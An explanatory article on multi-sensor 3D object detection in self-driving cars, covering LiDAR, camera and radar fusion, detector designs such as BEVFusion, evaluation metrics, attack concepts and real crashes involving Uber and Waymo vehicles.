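# Safety and Security of Multi-Sensor and 3D Object Detection in Self-Driving Vehicles

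## How a self-driving car detects objects in three dimensions

Three-dimensional (3D) object detection means locating the cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other obstacles around a vehicle and estimating the position, size and heading of each. Self-driving cars need it because their software uses real distances to plan the car's movements. An ordinary image detector draws a rectangle around each object in a photograph, which doesn't show how far away the object is. Modern 3D detectors are neural networks, programs whose internal numbers, called weights, are set by training on large collections of labelled road scenes. They take input from cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses.

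### From the sensors to the brakes

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a complete driving system for the CARLA simulator. The system's stages follow the usual order. At each time step, a LiDAR scan produces a point cloud, the set of 3D positions it measured. The detector turns the point cloud into a list of boxes, one for each road user. A tracker matches these boxes with those from the previous scan, so that repeated detections of one car count as one object, and calculates each object's speed from how far the centre of its box has moved. The planner uses the tracked objects and the route to produce waypoints, the positions the car should reach over the next moments. A controller converts the waypoints into steering and throttle. If a stationary car blocks the lane, the waypoints stop short of it and the vehicle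 brakes. Many systems add a prediction stage before planning to estimate where each tracked object will go in the next few seconds.

The tracker also filters detections. In the system of Schreier and colleagues, an object reached the planner only after the tracker had followed it for four consecutive frames. This removes detections that flicker on and off, but it slightly delays the report of every real object. A tracker can also keep an object on its list for a moment after the detector has lost it. Tracking therefore often prevents a single wrong frame from doing harm, but it usually doesn't stop an error that persists.

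Newer designs train detection, prediction and planning together as one "end-to-end" network. Many of them still detect objects as an intermediate step (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, 2026). According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the robotaxi company's current network also does this. It combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs objects and other learned features for the later steps.

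### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light in a dense grid of pixels, which makes it the best of the three sensors for telling a van from an ambulance or reading a sign. But it does not measure distance. A small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels, so a detector has to estimate depth from cues such as apparent size. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), describes the resulting errors as normally large. Darkness and fog also degrade the image.

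LiDAR measures distance directly. It sends out a short laser pulse, waits for the reflection, and applies the formula

d = ct/2

where d is the distance to the reflecting surface, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second) and t is the delay. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. With a delay of 200 nanoseconds, or 200 billionths of a second, the light has covered 60 metres and the surface is 30 metres away. An error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions, and each direction together with its distance gives one point of the cloud.

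Many LiDAR failures depend on how the sensor recognises an echo. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) describes the most common automotive type, in which a light detector converts incoming light into a voltage and a timing circuit records when that voltage crosses a threshold. Sunlight adds noise to the voltage. A high threshold keeps noise from triggering the timer but also discards faint echoes. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) gives a power equation in which the received signal falls with the square of the distance, so the sensor receives a hundredth as much light from a surface at 100 metres as from the same surface at 10 metres. Eye-safety rules prevent manufacturers from simply using a stronger laser. Fog, rain and dust also scatter the pulse, and pulses from another LiDAR can interfere with the measurement. A different type,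 frequency-modulated LiDAR, mixes the returning light with a copy of the outgoing light. This makes it much less sensitive to light from other sources and lets it measure speed directly, but it needs a higher-quality laser.

Point clouds also become sparser with distance. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that in KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset, objects more than 60 metres away average fewer than 10 LiDAR points but more than 400 image pixels.

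Radar uses radio waves. Movement towards or away from the sensor shifts their frequency (the Doppler effect), so radar directly measures an object's speed in that direction, and it keeps working in darkness, rain and fog. On the cars that recorded nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, radar also had a longer range than LiDAR, up to 250 metres compared with up to 70. However, radar gives only coarse detail. *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) rates its angular resolution as poor and also lists few returns per object and clutter (measurements that correspond to no real object of interest) as problems.

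### Boxes, confidence and two kinds of error

A 3D detection is a box described by eight values: three coordinates for its centre, its length, width and height, its heading angle, and its class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". Some detectors add a velocity. Each box also has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system discards boxes below a chosen cut-off, which Schreier and colleagues set at 0.3. The score is more a way to rank boxes than a probability, and a 0.6 from one detector need not mean the same as a 0.6 from another.

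A false positive is a reported object that does not exist, and a false negative is a real object that the detector fails to report. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Phantom objects and missed objects affect driving differently. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) calculates these effects from recorded drives. In one scene from the nuScenes dataset, a phantom object stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It would never have required hard braking, but the needless slowing would have added up to 7.2 metres per second, about 26 kilometres per hour. In a scene from another dataset, Argoverse 2, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Avoiding it would have taken braking of up to 2.4 metres per second squared,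 which is fairly gentle if begun in time, but a miss can delay the braking and so make it much harder. Both figures come from applying equations of motion to the recordings, not from measuring braking that the errors caused.

### Combining the sensors

Most self-driving cars carry several kinds of sensors because each kind fails in different conditions. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars (Waymo, 2024), and in February 2026 the company announced that it was starting fully autonomous operation with this system (Waymo, 2026). Combining data from different sensors is called sensor fusion. It depends on calibration, the measured position and orientation of each sensor relative to the others. Without calibration, the software cannot match pixels to the LiDAR points that belong to the same object.

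Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data. For example, a program might give each LiDAR point the colour of the corresponding camera pixel, then pass the coloured points to a single detector. No information is lost before the data are combined, but a small calibration error gives points the wrong colours.

In feature-level fusion each sensor first has its own network, which condenses the measurements into features, arrays of numbers that describe shapes and textures. A further network combines the features and produces the boxes, often on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground seen from above. Training settles how much weight each sensor gets, and engineers cannot easily read that weighting off afterwards. (Wang and colleagues count this design as early fusion too, since it happens before any detection is complete.)

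In late fusion, each sensor's detector produces its own list of bounding boxes, and a final step merges the lists. This is easy to inspect, but it needs a rule for cases where the detectors disagree. Accepting a detection from either sensor lets through every false detection, while requiring both to agree drops any object that one of them misses.

Wang and colleagues warn that adding sensors can make a detector worse if their data is fused carelessly, because one sensor's data can then act as noise for another.

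### Scoring a detector

To count errors, researchers need a rule for when a reported box matches a real object. The older rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the two boxes share divided by the volume that they cover together. Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long and the detector reports a box of the right size and heading, but 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together cover 5.5 metres. Width and height cancel out, so the IoU is 3.5/5.5 = 0.64. KITTI requires 0.7 for cars, so the box counts as a false positive and the car as a false negative.

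Overlap penalises position errors even more heavily for small objects. A pedestrian's box may be only 60 centimetres across, so a 60-centimetre shift across it brings the overlap to zero. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) therefore matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The misplaced car above fails the 0.5-metre limit and passes the 2-metre and 4-metre limits.

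Average precision (AP) then summarises performance over all confidence cut-offs. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually reduces precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, and its ideal value is 1 (or 100 per cent). The mean AP over all object classes is called mAP, which in nuScenes is also averaged over the four distance limits.

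The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes. It uses five average errors, for position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for instance):

NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors] / 10

Any error above 1 counts as 1. Caesar and colleagues give the figures for two early detectors, PointPillars, which uses LiDAR, and MonoDIS, which uses single camera images:

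| | PointPillars (LiDAR) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Position error (m) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Size error | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error (radians) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Attribute error | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 0.453 | 0.384 |

PointPillars, the lidar detector, and MonoDIS, the camera detector, have about the same mAP. MonoDIS scores lower on NDS, mainly because it locates objects less accurately and estimates their speed badly. AP also differs greatly by class. On cars, PointPillars scored 68.4 per cent and MonoDIS 47.8 per cent. On bicycles, whose thin frames reflect few laser pulses, PointPillars scored 1.1 per cent and MonoDIS 24.5 per cent. Part of the bicycle gap comes from training, since MonoDIS was trained on rare classes more often than they naturally occur.

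### What the scores leave out

Neither AP nor NDS takes account of where an object is relative to the car's path. Kaul and colleagues give the example of a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane, which lowers recall as much as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. The direction of a position error does not affect the score either. A box one metre too far away scores the same as a box one metre too close, although, as Liao and colleagues stress, the first makes the gap ahead look longer than it is. nuScenes also excludes any object that returned no LiDAR or radar signal, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes, so missing such an object does not lower a detector's score.

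Several groups have proposed scores that weight errors by danger. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) works through a KITTI scene with nine objects, in which the detector found five and reported no false positives. Precision was 100 per cent and recall 55.6 per cent, but the proposed safety score was zero because one of the missed objects was a cyclist the car might have hit. The zero comes from a rule in the metric, so it reflects a judgement about severity, not an observed crash. Using a different method, Kaul and colleagues found that 65 to 93 per cent of detection errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event.

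The standard scores are still useful. Schreier and colleagues tested 16 LiDAR detectors in a simulated car and compared each detector's scores with how the car drove. The correlation with the number of collisions was 0.91 for NDS and 0.90 for AP, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. All 16 detectors ran with the same planner, and another planner might depend on other details. Liao and colleagues report separate simulations in which the correlation with collision rate was 0.81 for NDS and 0.70 for mAP. It was 0.93 for a version of NDS that also rewards boxes for covering the side of the object nearest the car. When the same group retrained an end-to-end driving network to favour that near side, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, although its NDS dropped by a point.

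The scores rank detectors reasonably well on average, but an average over thousands of objects can still include the one miss that causes a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) altered the list of detected objects sent to the planner in simulated drives, searching for changes that kept the score high but made the car crash. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection against 389 correct ones, together with position errors averaging 6 centimetres and slight heading errors, was enough to cause a crash. The NDS of that sequence was 0.98. Before the search, the same planner had been tested on 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scenario without a collision.

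### Safety, security and what an attacker knows

Safety concerns detector errors that arise without an attacker, from fog, a dirty lens or an object unlike anything in the training data. Security concerns errors that someone causes on purpose. Both can produce the same wrong or missing box, but the risks are judged differently. For accidents, the natural measure is frequency. Sadeghi and colleagues found some reassurance on this point, because when they randomly altered errors that caused crashes, most soon stopped causing them. Each such error therefore lies within a small range of possible errors. That rarity protects much less against an attacker who can search for these errors. However, the researchers' search could edit the detector's output directly, while an attacker on the road has to work through the sensors or the scene.

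An attacker can cause detection errors by spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a sensor records as a genuine measurement. Another method is to use an adversarial object, a physical object with a shape or surface optimised to cause a detection error. The attacker may want the detector to report an object that doesn't exist, called a fabricated object, or to miss a real one, called a concealed object.

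Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the target, which can be the sensor or the detector. White-box attacks require knowledge of the target's internals, and black-box attacks do not. A white-box attack on a LiDAR uses details such as the timing of its pulses and how it selects echoes, while a black-box attack relies on what an outsider can observe. White-box access to a detector means having the network's structure and weights. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input value would change the output, and use them to find inputs that cause an error. Without gradients, the attacker has to try inputs and observe the results, or develop the attack on a different detector and hope it also works on the target.

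Someone can understand the sensor without knowing the detection network, or the other way around. For example, anyone can buy a LiDAR and take it apart without seeing the network that a car company runs on its data. In academic experiments, researchers often know more about the network than the sensor, because the weights of many research detectors can be downloaded for free while the inner workings of a commercial sensor are a trade secret.

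## A camera and LiDAR detector step by step: BEVFusion

BEVFusion is a 3D detector that combines camera images and LiDAR scans on a bird's-eye-view grid. Two papers from May 2022 share the title *BEVFusion*, one by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and one by Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) at Peking University and Alibaba. The two designs are similar, and both use feature-level fusion. The steps below describe the MIT version.

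### From camera pixels to a map of the ground

The detector receives a LiDAR scan and six photographs that cover the full circle around the car. It shrinks each photograph to 256 by 704 pixels. An image encoder (a neural network called Swin-T) then produces a list of features for every patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so each photograph becomes a grid of 32 by 88 patches.

The detector now has to work out where on the ground each patch belongs. This depends on how a camera projects the world onto an image. The pixel column in which a point appears is

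u = cx + fX/Z

where X is the distance of the point to the right of the camera's line of sight, Z is its distance ahead, f is the focal length in pixels and cx is the column at the centre of the image. A similar formula gives the row. Suppose f = 1000 and cx = 800. A LiDAR point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead then appears in column 800 + 1000 × 2/20 = 900.

Before applying the formula to a LiDAR point, the software must use the calibration to convert the point's position into the camera's coordinates. If the camera's recorded heading is wrong by one degree, the point in the example lands about 18 pixels to the side, which corresponds to about 35 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres.

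Going from the image back to the world is harder. A point 4 metres to the right and 40 metres ahead also appears in column 900, so a pixel gives a direction but no distance. BEVFusion deals with this using a method from Philion and Fidler's *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020). Instead of choosing one distance for each patch, the network assigns a probability to each of 118 possible distances, spaced half a metre apart between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the patch's features at every one of these distances, scaled by the probability:

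c_d = α_d c

Here c is the patch's list of features, α_d is the probability of distance d, and c_d is the scaled copy. If the network assigns 20 metres a probability of 0.6 and 40 metres a probability of 0.3, the features appear at 60 per cent strength at 20 metres and at 30 per cent strength at 40 metres. When a car's distance is uncertain, its features are therefore spread along the line of sight.

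Six cameras with 32 × 88 patches and 118 distances give about 2 million of these copies for each moment. The detector divides the ground into squares, for example 40 centimetres wide, and adds up all the copies that fall in each square, whatever their height. In earlier software this step alone took more than 500 milliseconds, enough time for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to travel 7 metres. Liu and colleagues reduced the time for converting images to the ground grid to 12 milliseconds. Most of this reduction came from new code that adds up the features of many squares in parallel. A smaller part came from computing in advance which square each copy belongs to, which is possible because the copies' positions depend only on the calibration. If a camera shifts on its mount, the stored assignments will be wrong until someone recalibrates it.

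### Merging the features and finding the boxes

The LiDAR branch is simpler because the sensor has already measured distance. The detector divides space into voxels, small blocks 7.5 centimetres wide. A LiDAR encoder computes features from the points in these voxels, and the detector flattens them vertically onto the same ground grid.

Every square now has two lists of features, one from the cameras and one from the LiDAR. BEVFusion joins them into one longer list. A convolutional network then combines the camera and LiDAR features, processing each square together with its neighbours. The neighbours help because an error in the estimated depth may have put a car's camera features a square or two away from its LiDAR features. Liang and colleagues also add a module that strengthens or weakens each kind of feature according to its average over the whole map, but in their tests this raised mAP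 by only 0.6 to 1.9 points.

The last part, the detection head, produces a map for each object class, with peaks at the predicted centres of objects. Further outputs give the size, heading and velocity of the object at each peak. The complete network takes 119 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, or 8.4 frames per second.

To measure what each sensor contributes, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the detector on nuScenes. The LiDAR version reached an mAP of 57.6 per cent, the camera version 33.3 and the combined version 66.4. The cameras added most for small and distant objects, which return few laser pulses. After longer training, the combined detector scored 70.2 per cent mAP and 72.9 per cent NDS on the nuScenes test set. A version that averaged several models led the leaderboard in 2022 with 75.0 per cent mAP. When Liu and colleagues used the same grid to map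 crosswalks, lane dividers and other road markings, however, the camera version beat the best LiDAR-only method by 8 points.

No step in BEVFusion checks whether the two sensors agree. If the network misjudges the depth of a car in the image, the camera features land in the wrong squares, and the network has to correct the position using the LiDAR features. If the LiDAR misses the car, only the smeared camera features are left. False LiDAR points put features into squares where the cameras may show an empty road, and whether the network outputs a box there depends on its training. BEVFusion seems to rely more on the LiDAR than on the cameras. In tests by Liang and colleagues, removing five of the six cameras lowered mAP only from 67.9 to 65.1 per cent, while limiting the LiDAR to half the circle around the vehicle lowered it to 46.4 per cent, even after retraining for that fault.

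### Detectors that use only one kind of sensor

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a LiDAR-only detector that many researchers still use for comparison. It divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide and treats the space above each one as a pillar. In KITTI scans, about 97 per cent of the pillars are empty. For each point in the rest, the detector takes nine numbers, including the point's position, its reflectance and its offset from the average of the points in the pillar. A small network turns these into 64 features, and the detector keeps the highest value of each feature among the pillar's points. The result is like an image of the scene from above, with 64 channels instead of three colours, so an ordinary image network can find the boxes around objects. PointPillars processes each scan in 16 milliseconds.

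The detector is fast but less reliable for pedestrians, because a point cloud contains shape but little texture. Lang and colleagues report that it easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, and in one scene it classified a pedestrian next to a table as a cyclist. Because each pillar keeps only the highest values, a single unusual point can change its features. PointPillars uses only LiDAR, so it has no other sensor to correct for false or missing points, but problems that affect only the cameras do not affect it.

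*BEVFormer* (2022) uses only cameras. Like BEVFusion, it works on a ground grid, but it fills the grid in the opposite direction. BEVFusion sends the features of each image patch to the squares where they might belong. In BEVFormer, each square has a query, a learned list of numbers that the network uses to gather matching features from the camera images and from the previous moment's grid. Liu and colleagues list a test score of 44.5 per cent mAP for BEVFormer and 60.3 per cent for CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector.

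Without a distance measurement, BEVFormer can recognise a car correctly and still put it in the wrong place. Features from the previous moment can help it track a briefly hidden car, but they can also carry an error forward. If a camera fails, the grid squares that only it covers get no new information. *LiteFusion* (2025) keeps BEVFormer as its base and adds LiDAR data projected onto the same grid.

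### Merging earlier or later

*PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) is an example of early fusion. An image network first gives every pixel a score for each object class. The method then uses the projection formula to find the pixel for each LiDAR point and attaches that pixel's scores to the point. Since the two sensors do not record at exactly the same time, it also corrects for the car's movement in between. An ordinary LiDAR detector then processes the "painted" points.

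The method helps where shapes are ambiguous. Vora and colleagues show a pedestrian and a pole 25 metres away that look almost the same in the point cloud but are easy to tell apart in the photograph. On nuScenes, painting raised the mAP of an improved PointPillars from 40.1 to 46.4 per cent. The gain was 16.8 points for traffic cones and 10.1 for bicycles, but only 1.9 for cars. On KITTI, however, painted PointPillars lost 4 points on the easiest cyclists.

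When the image network makes a mistake, the points keep their correct positions but carry the wrong class scores, which may mislead the detector. A calibration error has a similar effect at the edges of objects, where points can pick up the background's scores. If the LiDAR returns no points from an object, the method has nothing to paint, even if the camera shows the object clearly. The method also discards most of the image. Liu and colleagues report that with a 32-beam LiDAR like the one in nuScenes, fewer than 5 per cent of the camera features match a LiDAR point, which was one of their reasons for moving to the ground grid.

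Late fusion begins with finished detections. *CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) takes the 2D boxes of an image detector and the 3D boxes of a LiDAR detector, including the doubtful boxes that a detector would normally delete. It projects each 3D box into the image and pairs it with every camera box that it overlaps. For each pair, a small network receives the overlap, the two confidence scores and the distance of the 3D box. From these it calculates a new score for the 3D box. CLOCs raised the AP for cars on KITTI's moderate level from 72.55 to 78.45 per cent for the LiDAR detector SECOND, but only from 80.28 to 80.67 per cent for the stronger PV-RCNN.

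CLOCs keeps a 3D box on the list even if it has no matching camera box. It marks the missing camera evidence with the value −1, and the network learns from the training data how much confidence to give such a box. A false LiDAR box can therefore lose confidence when the cameras detect nothing there, but so can the box around a real car that the cameras missed. CLOCs can only change the scores of boxes that the LiDAR detector has proposed, so an object that appears only in the camera image gets no box, and a false camera detection cannot create an object by itself.

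Simple rules can capture part of this benefit. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* describes a rule that needs no training and lowers the confidence of a LiDAR box if no camera outline of the same class confirms it. The rule raised CenterPoint's mAP from 59.6 to 63.0 per cent, about half the gain from a trained fusion method.

Adding a camera through late fusion can also make detection worse. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) tested the CLOCs method on daytime, clear-weather scenes from aiMotive, a dataset with labels out to about 200 metres. The camera helped up to 50 metres, but beyond that AP fell from 0.458 with LiDAR alone to 0.424 with the camera added. A programming error is an unlikely explanation, because the same program had improved long-range detection on KITTI. The image detector was weak at long range, and its boxes properly overlapped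 only 32 per cent of the cars between 100 and 200 metres. Most of the loss disappeared when the fusion network adjusted the LiDAR score instead of replacing it. The result may not hold on other roads, since 83 per cent of the distant cars came from about two minutes of one drive.

### What radar adds

*DeepFusion*, by Drews, Feng and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch (2022), presents a detector for LiDAR, cameras and radar. Each sensor has its own encoder. The radar encoder uses a ground grid with half-metre cells and also takes the speed and strength of each return as input. The detector maps all three sets of features onto a common ground grid, adjusts them with a few network layers and adds them together.

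They tested it on cars up to 140 metres away in Bosch's recordings from Europe. Radar alone reached an mAP of 21.5 per cent, cameras alone 12.0 and the two together 32.9. Radar and cameras complement each other, but LiDAR alone reached 72.3. Adding cameras to LiDAR raised the score to 77.1, and adding radar as well raised it only to 77.5. On nuScenes, radar added 1.2 points for cars and 0.9 for pedestrians. Radar helped most in rain, where the detector with all three sensors lost the least accuracy.

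A further experiment suggests that cameras and radar fall so far short of LiDAR because the detector puts image features in the wrong places. DeepFusion needs 3D positions to move these features onto the ground. When Drews and colleagues took the positions from LiDAR points, but still used only camera and radar features, AP rose by up to 40 points, so the images already contained much of the necessary information.

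Radar's speed measurement also helps detection. Beuck and colleagues cite a test on the View-of-Delft dataset in which removing speed from a radar-only detector's input lowered its mAP from 38.0 to 29.1 per cent. In their own system, radar could raise the score of a distant LiDAR box that the camera had missed, but it had little effect beyond 50 metres, where AP rose from 0.448 to 0.451. LiDAR alone scored 0.458, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

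DeepFusion adds the features together, so a false radar return changes the sum in the affected squares, and the detection head receives only that sum. If the LiDAR and cameras show nothing there, the head may ignore the radar, but the design doesn't guarantee it. A false radar return has less effect in CLOCs-R because it cannot create a box, only change the score of one the LiDAR detector has already proposed.

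### The best results in 2026

BEVFusion's nuScenes scores are now more than four years old. The Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of 1,150 recorded scenes, provides a more recent measure of progress. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes its scoring. A predicted box must have an IoU with the real box of at least 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The main score, mAPH, is an mAP that gives less credit to boxes with an inaccurate heading. At the harder level, Level 2, it covers objects within 75 metres that have at least one LiDAR point. Because the rules differ, these scores are not comparable with those from nuScenes.

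*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported 81.8 per cent on this measure in May 2026, compared with 76.3 for the MIT version of BEVFusion and 80.2 for the next-best published detector. The comparison leaves out systems that average several models or use later frames, which a moving car would not have. Waymo's STELLAR merges its inputs much as BEVFusion does, by joining camera, LiDAR and radar features on a ground grid. It also uses a stored map of surfaces from earlier LiDAR and camera data.

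STELLAR is much larger than the earlier detectors. It has 483 million parameters and was trained on more than 50 million examples. Most of the labels came from another detector instead of people. A smaller version with 96 million parameters scored 66.8 per cent when trained only on the public dataset, 71.5 after training on the large set as well, and 75.7 after a further stage with 600,000 driving segments labelled by people. Adding cameras to LiDAR in the final stage of training made much less difference, as the table shows.

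| Study, data and score (per cent) | LiDAR | Camera | LiDAR + camera | LiDAR + camera + radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, nuScenes, mAP | 57.6 | 33.3 | 66.4 | – |
| Liang and colleagues, nuScenes, mAP | 64.9 | 22.7 | 67.9 | – |
| Drews and colleagues, Bosch recordings, cars only, mAP | 72.3 | 12.0 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| Li and colleagues, Waymo Open Dataset, Level 2 mAPH | 74.9 | – | 75.7 | – |

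The gain from adding cameras ranges from 0.8 to 8.8 points. It tends to be smaller when the LiDAR detector is already good. Liang and colleagues gained 18.4 points by adding cameras to PointPillars, but only 3 by adding them to the stronger LiDAR detector in the table. The scoring on the Waymo data may also understate the cameras' value, because it excludes objects with no LiDAR points, where a camera would help most.

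Some detectors now also predict occupancy. An occupancy grid divides space into small blocks and records whether each is occupied and by what kind of thing. It can represent a fallen branch or a load sticking out of a truck, which do not fit well into a box with a standard class. STELLAR has one output for occupancy and another for lanes and road edges. Adding these two tasks to the smaller version's training raised its box-detection score from 75.7 to 76.6 per cent. So far, STELLAR uses occupancy in addition to boxes, and Waymo's end-to-end driving network also still outputs objects.

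## Failures on public roads: Uber, Waymo and Tesla

Benchmark scores come from recorded drives, where a detection error cannot cause a crash. The main evidence from real traffic comes from crash investigations and the recall reports that manufacturers in the United States must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The cases below involve no known attacker, and different parts of the system failed in each. A car may miss an object entirely, or detect it but misjudge what it is, which is a classification failure. It may also identify the object correctly but predict its movement wrongly or respond badly, which is a planning failure in a broad sense.

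### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo SUV with one LiDAR on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (71 kilometres per hour), and a human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency. The street lights were on, but there was no crosswalk where the woman crossed.

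The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. In the timeline, "other" is the system's class for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor and class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | LiDAR: other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | LiDAR: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | LiDAR: vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | LiDAR: switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
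| 2.6 | LiDAR: bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | LiDAR: bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | LiDAR: other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | LiDAR: bicycle | In the car's path |

Two rules in the software explain the predicted paths. The first gave most objects a goal based on their class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally predicted to continue along that lane, while an "other" object had no goal and was predicted to stay where it was. The second made the system ignore an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. Each time the woman's class changed, the system lost the evidence that she was moving sideways and treated her as a new, stationary object. When a class lasted a little longer, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, which would not have taken her into the car's path either.

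Uber's system never classified the person crossing the road as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system could have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had consistently classified the person as a pedestrian.

There was enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was about 74 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that limit the stopping distance is

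v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

or about 42 metres if the braking builds up as gradually as Uber's rules required. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system finally predicted a collision, only about 22 metres were left.

The system still did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second delay in emergencies to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. Afterwards, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and its design did not allow hard braking only to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour). The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator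 would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber's engineers had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while their own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are probably optimistic.

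In Tempe, Uber's system detected the pedestrian but failed to classify her correctly, which made its prediction of her path wrong. Its braking rules then delayed braking during the last second. Average precision would reveal little of this because it scores each moment separately and does not measure whether an object keeps the same class over time. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the impact.

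### Waymo: poles, chains and water

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no human operator on board. The sixth-generation system described earlier, which has 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars, is in service alongside the fifth generation, which also combines all three sensor types. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles. Because Waymo owns them all, a recall usually means a software update rather than a visit to a workshop.

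The first of these recalls followed a prediction error. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was hurt. Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the software may have wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move, and it calls the situation exceptionally rare. But every car in the fleet had the same software, so any of them could make the same mistake in the same situation.

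In May 2024 an empty Waymo car in a Phoenix alley pulled over at low speed and hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
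- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score. It is presumably an estimate of the harm a collision would do, which would let a car drive over a plastic bag without braking. The car must have detected the pole to score it, so this looks like a classification failure combined with a gap in the map. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. The post also asks how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo corrected the software and the map in 672 cars.

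The cause is less clear for collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the automated driving system (ADS) detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", but does not say how many had each cause. The system may have missed some chains, because a chain across a driveway is thin and reflects few laser pulses, much like the bicycle frames that PointPillars detected poorly. This is only a guess, and it is a weaker explanation for the collisions with gates, which are much larger.

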